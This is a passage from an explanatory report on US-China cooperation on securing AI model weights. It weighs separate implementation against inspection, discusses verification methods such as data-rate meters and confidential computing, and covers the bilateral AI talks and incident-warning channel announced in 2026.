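The laboratory's reports could still leak secrets, even at 100 characters a day. A thief could not smuggle out a terabyte of weights this way in any realistic time, but a single report could carry an encryption key for them, which needs only 32 characters' worth of data. A fixed format would help, such as one that allows only the day's outgoing data volume and a yes or no for each alarm. This arrangement removes most of the fear of remote control and much of the fear of leaks, but the laboratory could still send false numbers.

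### Does anyone have to check?

People who think separate implementation is enough can argue that a laboratory usually wants to protect the weights of a model worth billions of dollars whether or not it has promised to, unlike a country that has promised to destroy a warhead but may secretly want to keep it. The two countries could then share what works and stay out of each other's buildings. Bucknall and colleagues consider agreed protocols one of the less difficult areas for cooperation, partly because the two sides can write down what both already know.

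The argument for inspection is that a laboratory may want to secure its weights and still fail to do so. Huawei's own rules required safe programming, but British inspectors still found hundreds of uses of unsafe functions. An AI laboratory in a hurry may decide that an isolated network slows its researchers down too much. If criminals then steal a dangerous model, people in other countries could also suffer, and the laboratory would not bear all the consequences of its decision. Without inspection, a foreign government would have only the laboratory's word that such a theft could not happen.

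The best reply to this is that the inspectors themselves may steal, as American officials feared when Russia demanded to read source code. Inspectors could also learn secrets that are easier to carry away than weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) identifies 44 ways to steal the methods behind AI systems, and notes that a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of these methods.

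Supporters of inspection can answer that inspectors don't have to see everything. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) sets out six layers of checks. Some are on the chips themselves, and others include devices that tap network cables, sensors that estimate computing from outside the chip, and whistleblower programmes. The checks are meant for rules on developing and using AI, but some would also suit weight security. A trusted meter on a building's only outgoing cable could confirm that data leaves slowly, without showing what is inside. Inspectors would still have to check that there was no second cable and that nobody had carried the weights out on a disk.

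Bucknall and colleagues do not rule out either position. They suggest researching how third parties could confirm, without access to the weights, that security is adequate, as nuclear inspectors check facilities under safeguards. Both governments would need to trust the third party, and Crypto AG's history is a warning against choosing one only because it comes from a neutral country.

Gekker and colleagues hope that confidential computing could let laboratories prove to each other that they have strong protections. This could work between two American companies that both trust Nvidia and Intel. It would do much less to convince Beijing, especially after the physical attacks of 2025.

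Separate implementation is probably enough if the aim is only to prevent more thefts, because better security helps even if the rival doesn't trust it. It is not enough if one country's concessions depend on the other's security. For example, the United States might agree to slow its AI development only if Chinese laboratories could keep their strongest models from third parties. It would then need evidence that they could, and the methods for getting that evidence are the least developed part of all these proposals.

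### The talks since September 2026

American and Chinese officials held a dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, according to Bucknall and colleagues. On 24 September 2026, China's commerce ministry said the two countries had discussed AI within their trade talks for the first time, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). After President Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington that week, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

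On 10 November, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the United States and China to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in control. The two sides had also agreed to set up a direct channel to warn each other of serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The report of his remarks does not mention the security of weights.

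Sharing testing practices requires little trust, because each side can try the other's methods on its own models. The warning channel is also a modest proposal, but it needs more preparation. Paul Triolo, the consultant who had doubted the accusation against the H20, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first need rules requiring their own companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on which incidents to pass on. He added that the channel's survival would depend on how well it protected sensitive information.

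Six days after Bessent spoke, the United States restricted remote access to some advanced chips. Xi still told Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November that the two countries should coordinate more on AI safety and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported that the leaders promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) claims that they agreed on basic safety rules, but neither government seems to have confirmed this or published any rules.

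The warning channel could one day help protect weights. If a criminal group stole a powerful model from an American laboratory, a quick warning would give Chinese hospitals and power companies time to prepare for attacks using it. A laboratory that suspected Chinese intelligence of the theft would be much less willing to send a warning, because the thieves would learn that someone had noticed. Neither government appears to have said whether stolen weights would count as a serious incident.
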